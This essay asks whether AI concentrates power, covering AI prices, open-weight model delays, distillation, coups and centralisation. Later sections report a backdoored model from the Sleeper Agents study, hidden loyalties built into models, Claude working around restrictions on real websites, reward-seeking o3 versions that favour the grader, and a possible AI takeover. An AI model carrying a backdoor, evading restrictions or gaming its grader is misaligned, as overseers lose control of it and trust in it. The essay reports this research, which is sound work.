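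Some of the forces that helped platforms grow are weaker in AI. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Conversations with users can improve a model, which favours the company with the most users, but Korinek and Vipra don't think these conversations are the main source of a model's quality. Lagging companies can also catch up if each additional conversation improves a model less than the one before.

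A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, which may extend its lead. This feedback loop, which platforms did not have, could be the force that matters most. When Korinek and Vipra described it in 2024, AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, and it now writes most of the code at the leading developers. If improvements don't become too much harder to find, one company could eventually leave the others behind. A company could also gain control by owning several stages of the supply chain. For instance, a cloud company that builds its own models could refuse to rent chips to its rivals.

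### Prices that fall thirteenfold a year

The best evidence against lasting concentration is how fast old capabilities become cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games at different dates. They found this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

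On one test of PhD-level science, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price of reaching a given score usually falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

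The figure is an imperfect measure of what AI costs people. Investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall may be a subsidy that could end. Because the figure is based on benchmark questions, it also leaves out the cost of checking an AI's work, which may fall much more slowly. List prices for older abilities have fallen less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, or only about threefold a year. In August the Chinese developer DeepSeek more than doubled some of its prices, the first such rise that Mozilla recorded for an open-weight model. Prices have fallen very quickly, but a long-run rate of 13-fold is less certain.

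### Absolute gains and a constant gap

Suppose that prices do continue to fall 13-fold a year, and that each year the best models manage a harder task, which costs $1 million when it first becomes possible:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1,000,000 | Impossible | Impossible |
| In one year | $77,000 | $1,000,000 | Impossible |
| In two years | $5,900 | $77,000 | $1,000,000 |

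A small firm that can spend $77,000 on a task can't do any of these today. In a year it can do A, and in two years it can do A and B. Its absolute power grows greatly, but a large firm that can spend $1 million is always one task ahead, so the small firm stays exactly a year behind.

If prices fall at the same rate for everyone, the length of the delay depends on how much more the large firm can spend:

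delay in years = log(large budget ÷ small budget) ÷ log(13)

A firm with a tenth of the budget is about 11 months behind, and one with a thousandth of the budget is 2.7 years behind. If prices fell 100-fold a year instead of 13-fold, the 11-month delay would shrink to six months. Cheaper AI shortens the delay, but removes it only if large firms stop spending more on harder tasks.

*The Price of Progress (2025)* finds that the price of running frontier models has risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen. If the newest task cost $1 million this year and $3 million next year, a firm whose budget stayed at $77,000 would go from 12 months behind to about 17.

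Frontier companies also sell cheap models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that this is one reason open-weight models threaten them less than people suppose. For example, the company that first sold the ability for 30 cents later sold it for almost nothing with GPT-5.6 Luna. Falling prices can therefore spread the use of AI widely while a few companies still own it.

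How much a delay matters depends on the task. A model that translates a hospital leaflet well today will translate it just as well next year, even if better models exist by then. But in a lawsuit or on a stock market, people compete directly, and the side with the better model may win even if both models are far better than today's. Falling prices therefore guarantee an increase in people's absolute power, but not in their power relative to others.

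### How far behind are open-weight models?

The time open-weight models take to match a frontier model is a useful measure of how long the frontier companies keep an ability to themselves.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

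Other measures give longer delays:

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI describes the four-month gap as about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity is GLM-5.3, from Zhipu. The longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity may be a reason to doubt the overall indexes, since developers often aim at the best-known benchmarks.

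The gap between open and closed models has repeatedly narrowed and widened. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compares models on four benchmarks, with the best result of each period set to 100. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. Newer closed models then moved ahead again.

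This makes it risky to extend a trend line. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) showed that the trend on one benchmark, if it continued, would bring the delay to zero on 3 December. Doubleword, which sells AI software, warned that the average delay across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a delay of three months.

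The gap in capability can also grow while the delay stays constant. If frontier models start to improve twice as fast, a model four months behind is missing twice as much progress as before. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the delay between the companies' staff and everyone else is probably longer than any of these figures.

Even an older model can do serious damage, or prevent it. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A model weaker than the best was enough because it could produce the attacks in the few days or weeks before the update arrived.

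### Learning from the leader

Matching a leading AI model months after its release costs much less than developing it did. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released six months later, scored about as well and took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, roughly 1% as many. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, but even if the estimate is ten times too high, Kimi was still much cheaper to train.

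Developers can follow the leaders cheaply through distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and trains a weaker model to produce the same text. DeepSeek demonstrated this with its own models in January 2025. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model by trial and error and another on the outputs of its much larger R1. The copy trained on R1's outputs solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 47% for the copy trained by trial and error.

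Distillation spreads abilities, but the follower still depends on the leader, which can obstruct it by hiding its model's reasoning or closing suspicious accounts. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could make its model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competitor, without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Distillation also makes it harder for leaders to earn back what they spent, so if distillation became too easy, fewer companies might pay for the next frontier model. It is therefore more likely to keep followers within a few months of the leaders than to put them ahead.

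Another idea is to pool computers in many places. Chips normally have to exchange results after every step of training, so developers put them in one building and connect them with very fast cables. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. With eight groups, the method produced a model as good as one trained in the usual way, with 500 times less communication.

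The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By a standard rule, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² calculations

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, released the next year, is about 1,100 times as large. Volunteers and small companies have surely managed larger runs since, but their runs would have to grow faster than those of the frontier companies to catch up. Frontier companies can also spread training over several sites, as Google did in 2023 when it trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre, so a model trained in several places can still have a single owner.

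### Lock-in through memory

A company could keep its users even after its rivals' models became equally good. AI assistants increasingly remember what people have told them about their work, health and families. Someone who has used an assistant for two years would have to explain all this again to a new one, so they may not switch to a rival that is only slightly better or cheaper. Korinek and Vipra expect this reluctance to switch to make a dominant company much harder to displace.

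In Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, the software entrepreneur Alex Komoroske accepts that models may have to be centralised because they cost so much. He thinks the greater danger is that the company that owns the model will also store everyone's personal context. He proposes that people share large models but keep their personal context somewhere the model's owner can't read it, and take it with them when they switch models.

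That would weaken the link between owning a model and having power over its users. However, a model can't use a person's context without receiving at least some of it, so the person must either trust whoever runs the model or have technical protection against them. Komoroske runs a technology start-up, Common Tools, and his essay argues for a design without giving evidence that people would choose it. Most people could already move their email or photographs to another company, but few do.

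### Three tests for language models

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, has applied Orwell's rule to language models. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, he thought it looked much more like a tank than a musket. By August 2025 he was less sure, and in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025) he proposed three things to watch.

Stanley asks whether training AI models will become "big science", like a particle collider, or something many people can do. For frontier models, it clearly has become big science, since few universities or governments could pay billions for each new version. But Stanley is concerned with the models people want to use, which need not be the best. Kimi K2.5 suggests that a capable company can train a very good model for a small fraction of the cost, though even that is far more than a university department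 or campaign group could afford.

Stanley's second test is whether people can run good models on their own hardware, which would stop large companies from spying on them or cutting them off. Whether they can depends on how good the models need to be. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. In Mozilla's figures from September 2026, the best model for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top model on a widely used index, and the best for a single server scored 10 points below. The best open-weight model of any size was three points below.

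The strongest open-weight models have also become too large for a home computer. According to Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, so holding them would require at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A hospital or a newspaper could buy such a system, but most individuals would have to rent one. Renters could choose among many hosts, so no single company could easily cut them off.

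The third test is the health of open models and research. By some measures, open models are thriving. Mozilla's survey found that 79% of developers used them and 71% used closed ones. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, so this doesn't mean most people use open ones. Developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get an open model into a finished product than a closed one, which Mozilla blames on poor tools rather than on the models.

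Open research is in worse condition. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data, so outsiders can run and alter these models but cannot rebuild them. A Swiss public consortium did publish the weights, data and code of its national model, so full openness is possible, though not yet at the frontier. Leading companies used to publish much of their research, but they became more secretive after ChatGPT's success. They also hire many of the people who might otherwise do open research. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that the share of new American AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. Mozilla and Konwinski both campaign for open AI, but Mozilla's finding about training data is more convincing because it weakens Mozilla's own case.

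On Stanley's tests, then, frontier models still look like tanks. Older models look more like muskets, although only a few factories can make them.

### Will AI follow the mainframe?

In *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak asks whether AI might move from mainframes to desks, as computing once did. He compares today's AI systems with the IBM machines of the 1960s, which were also large, expensive and increasingly part of military work. The hobbyists of the 1970s wanted small computers that would free people from such machines, and they largely got them.

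Barak, who works on AI safety, doesn't expect hardware alone to repeat this, because computers became smaller, while scaling laws push developers to build ever larger AI systems. He worries that concentration of power, in the hands of a few companies or of AI itself, could be the "default path". Still, he argues that scaling "does not determine the social or economic outcome", because people and legislators can decide how much efficiency or safety to give up for individual freedom.

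The comparison with mainframes is better than it first appears, because small models have become cheap and capable, as small computers did. But a 1980s office with a personal computer rarely competed directly with the owner of a mainframe, whereas a small firm with last year's AI model may well compete with a company that has this year's.

Barak is right that a high fixed cost doesn't determine who has power. Electricity networks are also very expensive to build, and most towns have only one, but the law in many countries stops the owner from refusing customers or charging similar customers different prices. Korinek and Vipra suggest similar rules for AI models, along with common technical standards that would make it easier to switch between models. Rules like those for electricity would leave ownership concentrated but limit what the owners could do.

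Such rules may conflict with safety. A power company doesn't need to know what its customers plan to do with the electricity, but an AI developer may have good reason to refuse someone who wants help with a biological weapon. Korinek and Vipra accept that governments might have to give up some competition if models become dangerous enough. A law that guaranteed access would then need exceptions, and whoever decided on them would gain power, as with Pope's licensing panel.

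## Can AI replace the people whose cooperation rulers need?

The high cost of frontier models limits who can own them, but owning one is not enough to control a country. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. If AI could do their work instead, the public might lose one of its oldest protections against rulers.

### Why rulers depend on others

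In August 1991, Soviet hardliners trying to depose Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Officials have a less visible kind of power, because they know what is happening in their district and decide how strictly to apply a rule. Workers can strike, as Polish shipyard workers did in 1980 when they forced a communist government to accept an independent trade union. Taxpayers can ask for something in return for their money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their people because they depended on them for labour, taxes and military service.

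Selectorate theory is a general theory of whom a ruler has to please. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. It might be half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship.

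Suppose a clean water system costs $100 million and is worth $1,000 to each supporter. A ruler who needs 500,000 supporters would have to spend $500 million to please them as much with cash, so he builds the water system, and everyone else gets clean water too. A ruler who needs only 1,000 supporters can give them $1,000 each for $1 million and leave the water dirty. Cash is cheaper when he needs fewer than 100,000 supporters. If AI let a ruler do without most of his supporters, the number he needs might fall below 100,000 without any change in the law.

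Supporters in a small coalition also need little reward to stay loyal. If a ruler needs 1,000 people out of a selectorate of a million, a supporter who helps a rival take over has roughly a one in a thousand chance of a lasting place in the rival's coalition, so he has good reason not to defect.

In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) add the threat of revolution. Free speech and free assembly make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but they also help people organise a revolt. Suppose a ruler can collect 100 in taxes from an open society and 60 from a closed one. Closing it costs him 40% of his revenue. If he also receives 900 from oil, he loses only 4%. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments facing revolutionary pressure tended to provide fewer public goods and become more authoritarian if they had income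 from natural resources or foreign aid, and to provide more public goods and become more democratic if they didn't.

The evidence for the wider theory is weaker than its logic. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, re-ran tests from the theory's main book, which claimed that coalition size explained most of the benefits of democracy. The book's statistical method in effect left democracy out of the calculation. When Clarke and Stone put it back, 33 of the 70 estimates either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too large. Clarke and Stone did not examine the later finding about oil and aid, but their results are a reason to use the theory as a guide to rulers' incentives rather than as an empirically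 established law.

### Which people could AI replace?

A security force strong enough to control the public is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Feldstein argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* that AI helps autocrats with this loyalty problem and also makes surveillance cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that earlier technologies mostly made a state's workers more productive, whereas AI could make the state more capable and less dependent on people at the same time.

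| People a ruler needs | What AI does in 2026 | What replacing them would take |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Identifies faces and possible targets, and helps steer some drones | Machines that can patrol, make arrests and hold a city with few human operators |
| Officials | Reads messages, drafts documents and scores cases | Systems that can run a ministry, including its unusual cases |
| Workers | Writes most of the code at the leading AI developers | AI and robots that can keep farms, ports and power stations running through a strike |
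| Taxpayers | Earns income for a few companies, while labour has long received about 60% of American output | An economy in which AI produces most of the income and the state can tax it |

Nobody has built the systems in the last column. The smaller change in Chinese police hiring, from patrols towards desk jobs, is closer to what governments can achieve now.

However, a ruler could gain a lot of freedom by replacing only some of these people. Suppose an illegal order requires 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is:

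0.99^1,000 = about 1 in 23,000

If AI cuts the number of people from 1,000 to 20, the chance rises to 0.99^20, or 82%, even though each person is no more obedient than before. Real colleagues share fears and loyalties, so a large conspiracy is safer than this calculation implies, but still much harder to keep secret than a small one.

### Loyalty for sale

Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AIs will probably be much easier to control than people. An employer can choose what an AI sees, try thousands of instructions on it, and erase its memory of each attempt. A developer can also choose its training data, decide which behaviour to reward, and test the result in millions of situations. Schools and propaganda ministries have no such precise ways to shape people. Some researchers also alter a model's internal workings directly, which no employer could legally do to an employee's brain.

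Pope points out that a $50 million procedure to make one person perfectly obedient would waste money, but the same procedure for an AI would be a bargain because its owner could run many copies. At present, every person is born with some intelligence that nobody else owns. A billionaire who wants more of it has to hire people, who may object or resign. Pope expects a society where the rich and powerful can "directly convert money into extremely loyal intelligence".

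Pope doesn't think jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, show that AIs are uncontrollable, because the model is still under someone's control, the user's rather than the developer's. That is a fair point, but it is less reassuring for a ruler. If a dissident can talk a police system into ignoring her, she has the kind of answer to a weapon that Orwell thought could change who benefits from it.

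Pope also recognises that AI can spread power, because trained models are cheap to run and let many people use skills that used to be scarce. He expects this to slow centralisation but not stop it.

### A sudden seizure or a slow loss

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider how a small group might use such a workforce to take over a country. They worry that AI systems might serve one leader instead of the law, that someone at a developer could build hidden loyalties into a model before an army or a ministry adopts it, and that a few people might have access to much better AI than everyone else. Economies of scale in training make the last danger more plausible.

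Some experimental evidence suggests that developers could build hidden loyalties into AI models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. This shows that a developer can hide a simple rule in a model, but not that anyone could hide a plan to serve a particular general for years, through many updates and tests.

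Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route that needs no plot. A ministry automates benefit claims because software is cheaper, and an army automates because its rivals have. Each decision may make sense, and the public may enjoy less crime and better services. But the state gradually stops needing people's work, taxes and consent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries whose governments live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. They expect elections to continue, while politicians increasingly rely on AI for advice and for writing and carrying out laws.

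Disempowerment can be relative, where people have less influence even though they may be richer than ever, or absolute, where they cannot secure even basic needs. In either case, power might not end up with a human elite. If leaders cannot understand or replace the systems that advise them, the public has lost power, but the leaders have not clearly gained it.

The comparison with oil is useful but inconclusive, because Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. Citizens could similarly tax AI companies and share the proceeds while they still have enough votes and economic influence to insist on it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those companies will use their growing wealth to shape laws and opinion, so such a tax will become harder to introduce the longer people wait.

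*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If progress stalls while states still need millions of workers, or if voters limit automation early, disempowerment might stop halfway. The pressures Kulveit and colleagues identify are plausible, but nobody has measured whether they are stronger than the political resistance to them.

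### Hayek's case against the planner

A ruler with perfectly obedient AI would still have to know what to order. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought lack of knowledge was the main obstacle to central planning. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board could run a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could have the facts it needed.

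Those facts are scattered among millions of people and change all the time. A shipper knows which vessel will leave half empty this week, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a substitute. People cannot put much of this knowledge into words, and by the time they reported the rest, it would be out of date. Hayek thought markets work because prices summarise this knowledge. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

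This argument also explains some of the political power of people far from the capital. If only local people know enough to make good decisions, a ruler who wants a productive country has to leave many decisions to them.

### How AI could move knowledge to the centre

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether AI weakens Hayek's argument. One of their examples is a chain of cafés, which in the simplest version of their model has a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager can put effort into things like learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but the contract can't specify all this effort in advance. A manager who owns her café can keep running it if she falls out with headquarters, so she has more to gain from the effort.

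Let *v* be what a little more effort adds when the manager works with headquarters on only her café. If headquarters controls and coordinates both cafés, the same effort adds *λv*. If she runs her café without headquarters, it adds only a fraction *α* of *v*.

The model divides profits by averaging what each person adds over every order in which the three could join the business. The manager joins after headquarters but before the other manager in one order out of six. She joins before headquarters in half of them, when she has only what she owns. In the remaining third she joins last, and ownership makes no difference. Her incentives that depend on ownership are therefore:

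- If headquarters owns both cafés: *λv*/6
- If each manager owns her café: *v*/6 + *αv*/2

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when:

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Headquarters also makes more effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is more efficient whenever this condition holds, and sometimes when it doesn't. If *α* is 0.2, coordination has to raise the return on her effort by more than 60%.

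Hayek's argument changes the result. If a café is worthless without local knowledge that only its manager can have, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café whose manager is absent. Managers who don't own their cafés also lose the independence that made their effort worthwhile, so it is more efficient for them to own the cafés.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI can reverse this in two ways. The first is by making local knowledge transferable. AI can learn from sales records, customer conversations and the way experts work, and headquarters can store and copy what the AI has learned. Central ownership is then again the better arrangement if coordination is valuable enough.

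The second channel is the capacity to process information. Suppose there are *N* cafés, but headquarters can handle information from only *K* of them. With similar managers, central ownership is more efficient if:

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, this gives:

| Cafés headquarters can handle | How much coordination must multiply the return on effort |
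|---|---|
| 10 | More than 12 times |
| 50 | More than 2.4 times |
| 100 | More than 1.2 times |

A headquarters that can handle only ten cafés would need implausibly large gains from coordination, but a modest gain is enough if AI lets it handle all of them.

### When control stays dispersed

The result depends heavily on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's assumption that managers cannot work together without headquarters. If the managers' own AI agents could arrange joint deliveries or shared staff, the cafés might get much of the benefit of coordination without giving up their independence. They also assume that coordination multiplies returns by the same amount whichever cafés take part, which simplifies the mathematics but is unlikely to be true.

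The argument also depends on knowledge moving from local managers to headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI could also give local managers what headquarters knows, which might make it newly practical for them to operate independently. Bloom and colleagues found something similar in factories, where plant managers with good databases had more autonomy. In the café model, though, central control is still the better arrangement if the gains from coordination are large enough.

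The people in the model also choose whichever arrangement creates the most value. But a real ruler may centralise even when it makes the country poorer, because he cares more about staying in power. Employees have reasons to resist too. A manager who suspects that the company will copy her knowledge and then replace her may keep the best of it to herself.

Even with very capable AI, some decisions may stay local. Models trained on past data can do badly in rare cases, which matters in medicine. A rover on Mars must act on its own because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Laws may require a human judge or doctor, and people may want one anyway. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy, but this prediction follows largely from their assumption that AI will eventually do all the cognitive work people can do.

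Some centralisation of this kind happened long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each shop stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These cases fit the model, but market shares don't show who makes decisions inside a company, and retailers also grew for other reasons.

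Running Walmart is also easier than running a country. Walmart can see other companies' prices, and it loses customers if it guesses wrong. Its data are informative because shoppers can buy what they like. A planner who abolished the market would lose those prices, and a ruler who punished people for their choices would make those choices less informative. AI can process knowledge that people reveal, but they may stop revealing it if the ruler changes the consequences of doing so.

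### Would the AI obey?

Pope wrote in 2023 that each new OpenAI assistant had been better behaved than the last. Evidence from 2026 gives rulers less reason to expect a perfectly loyal AI workforce. Anthropic reported that October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

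A July study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026), tested whom a model tries to please. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. A ruler who replaced his officials with such models might find that they pursue a good score at the expense of what he wants, a familiar problem with human officials.

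But such disobedience gives citizens little protection. The Alpha officers refused an order to attack people, whereas a model that games its targets might just as easily invent evidence against citizens. If AI systems disobeyed on a large scale, they might also take power for themselves instead of returning it to the public. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use people to control it, which would help misaligned systems take over. This risk should deter a careful plotter, but plotters are often overconfident.

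A more promising idea is to train AI to refuse unlawful orders. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. If this worked reliably, it could be a stronger check than human conscience, because every copy would refuse, whereas a commander of human soldiers can usually find some who will obey.

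The same uniformity is also a weakness, because an owner who trains the refusal out of one copy can replace all the others with it. Anyone who has a model's weights can usually do this, so the protection is greatest when the ruler depends on a developer he cannot force to cooperate. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that even a democratic government may put great pressure on a developer to remove its limits. In addition, Anthropic's constitution covers its mainstream models but not every specialised one.

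A model must also recognise an unlawful order. A soldier in a square can see whether the crowd is armed, but an AI may have only the information its owner gives it. A plotter could tell one copy to find the addresses of suspected terrorists and another to plan police routes, without telling either the operation's purpose. Current models refuse some harmful requests, but nobody knows how they would behave if they made up most of a police force.

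### The autocrat's information problem

When a ruler punishes criticism, less of it reaches him or the data his AI learns from. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could therefore make autocrats worse at understanding the world. In a democracy, people can protest when a system treats them unfairly, and their complaints help officials correct it. A dictator's AI, trained on censored posts and flattering reports, may wrongly indicate that everyone is content and recommend more of the policies that people secretly hate.

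The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), he used 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a social media company's model for rating how politically sensitive a post is. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that AI became less accurate at censorship where there had already been more censorship and repression. People who fear punishment post fewer forbidden opinions or disguise them with puns, so the model has fewer clear examples to learn from. Yang's result is better evidence than the original essay offered, as Farrell himself described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims".

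However, a censor can look for examples elsewhere. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, warn that data from democracies are useful for repressive AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that posts from X or Facebook might supply some of the missing examples, though it expects limits to this approach. Someone writing freely in Taipei may not use the same jokes and code words as someone avoiding the censors in Beijing. Yang's test also predates the language models of 2026, which were trained on far more text and may need fewer local examples.

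Foreign data would help a government more with recognising criticism than with finding out how many of its own citizens agree. A model can learn to detect forbidden jokes from examples, but estimating how many people would join a revolt requires the honest opinions that frightened people hide, as East Germany's rulers found in 1989.

Rulers also get bad information from their own officials. In *Juking the Stats*, Jeremy Wallace compared Chinese provinces' reported economic growth with growth in electricity use, which gets less political attention. The gap widened in years when provincial leaders changed, which suggests that officials were inflating the figures. AI could help rulers check such reports against electricity use, satellite images and bank records, without relying on anyone to speak freely.

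A ruler may still need his officials' cooperation to install a system that would make him less dependent on them. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported on Zero Trust, an experimental Chinese system that searched government databases for signs of corruption. It had helped catch more than 8,000 officials in a small number of counties and cities, but some local governments had stopped using it.

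The information problem affects an autocrat's ability to govern well more than his ability to repress people he has already identified. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* says that surveillance in Xinjiang is working as intended. A government that treats a whole ethnic group as suspect doesn't need to know much about what each person thinks. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that rulers still have to choose between false alarms, which provoke a backlash, and missed threats. But a backlash endangers a ruler only if people can act on their anger, which again depends on whether soldiers, officials and workers will obey him.

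### Can rival owners check one another?

If several groups have powerful AI, any one of them may find it harder to use AI against the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and important parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and between countries. Rival developers could also test one another's models for hidden loyalties, and a parliament could use its own AI to examine what the government is doing.

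The benefit could be large. Suppose an army uses one model, and there is a 10% chance that someone has secretly made it loyal to a particular general. If important orders instead need the approval of three models from different developers, and their risks are independent, the chance that all three have been compromised is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

The risks may not be independent, though. Developers train on similar data and sometimes on one another's outputs, so their models can share weaknesses. A president could also put the same pressure on all three companies. Commanders might resist the extra checks because they slow decisions in a war and a rival's forces may not have similar checks.

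Rivals also have to be close in ability to check each other's power, and today's three leading companies may not stay so close. A company three months behind can still compete for customers, but it may catch up too late to stop a coup that takes three days. Competition between countries may prevent one from ruling the rest, but it also gives each government a reason to automate its army and bureaucracy.

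A country could instead deliberately keep some of its dependence on people. For example, it could require human officers to approve and carry out arrests, and protect those who refuse unlawful orders. Such a law would preserve the check that stopped the Soviet coup plotters in 1991, but its supporters would have to persuade governments to accept forces that might be slower and more expensive than a rival's.

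## Does access to AI give ordinary people more power?

Rulers may use AI to replace officials and soldiers, but citizens may also use it for legal, programming and research work they could never afford to hire people to do. If both happen, the balance of power depends on which side gains more.

### When scarce skills become cheap

In 2023 the economist Noah Smith argued on his blog, Noahpinion, that AI might reverse a forty-year trend in which new technology mostly rewarded the highly educated. He compared older software to a shovel, because it added to abilities people already had, and generative AI to a steam shovel, whose operator needs little strength. When a machine can supply a skill, people who have it are less scarce and lose some of the pay and status that scarcity gave them. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, the labour economist Autor (2024) similarly hoped that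 AI would let many more workers use expertise that now belongs to a few.

Smith was writing mainly about pay, but his argument also applies to power. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a customer's $2,000 claim and a lawyer would cost $5,000. The customer gives up, so the insurer can routinely refuse such claims. If AI helps her write a competent appeal for $50, she will probably fight, and the insurer has a reason to pay. The insurer can use AI too, but it already had good lawyers, so it gains much less from extra legal help than she does. Equal access to AI could therefore reduce an institution's power relative to ordinary people, even if the institution uses far more AI than they do.

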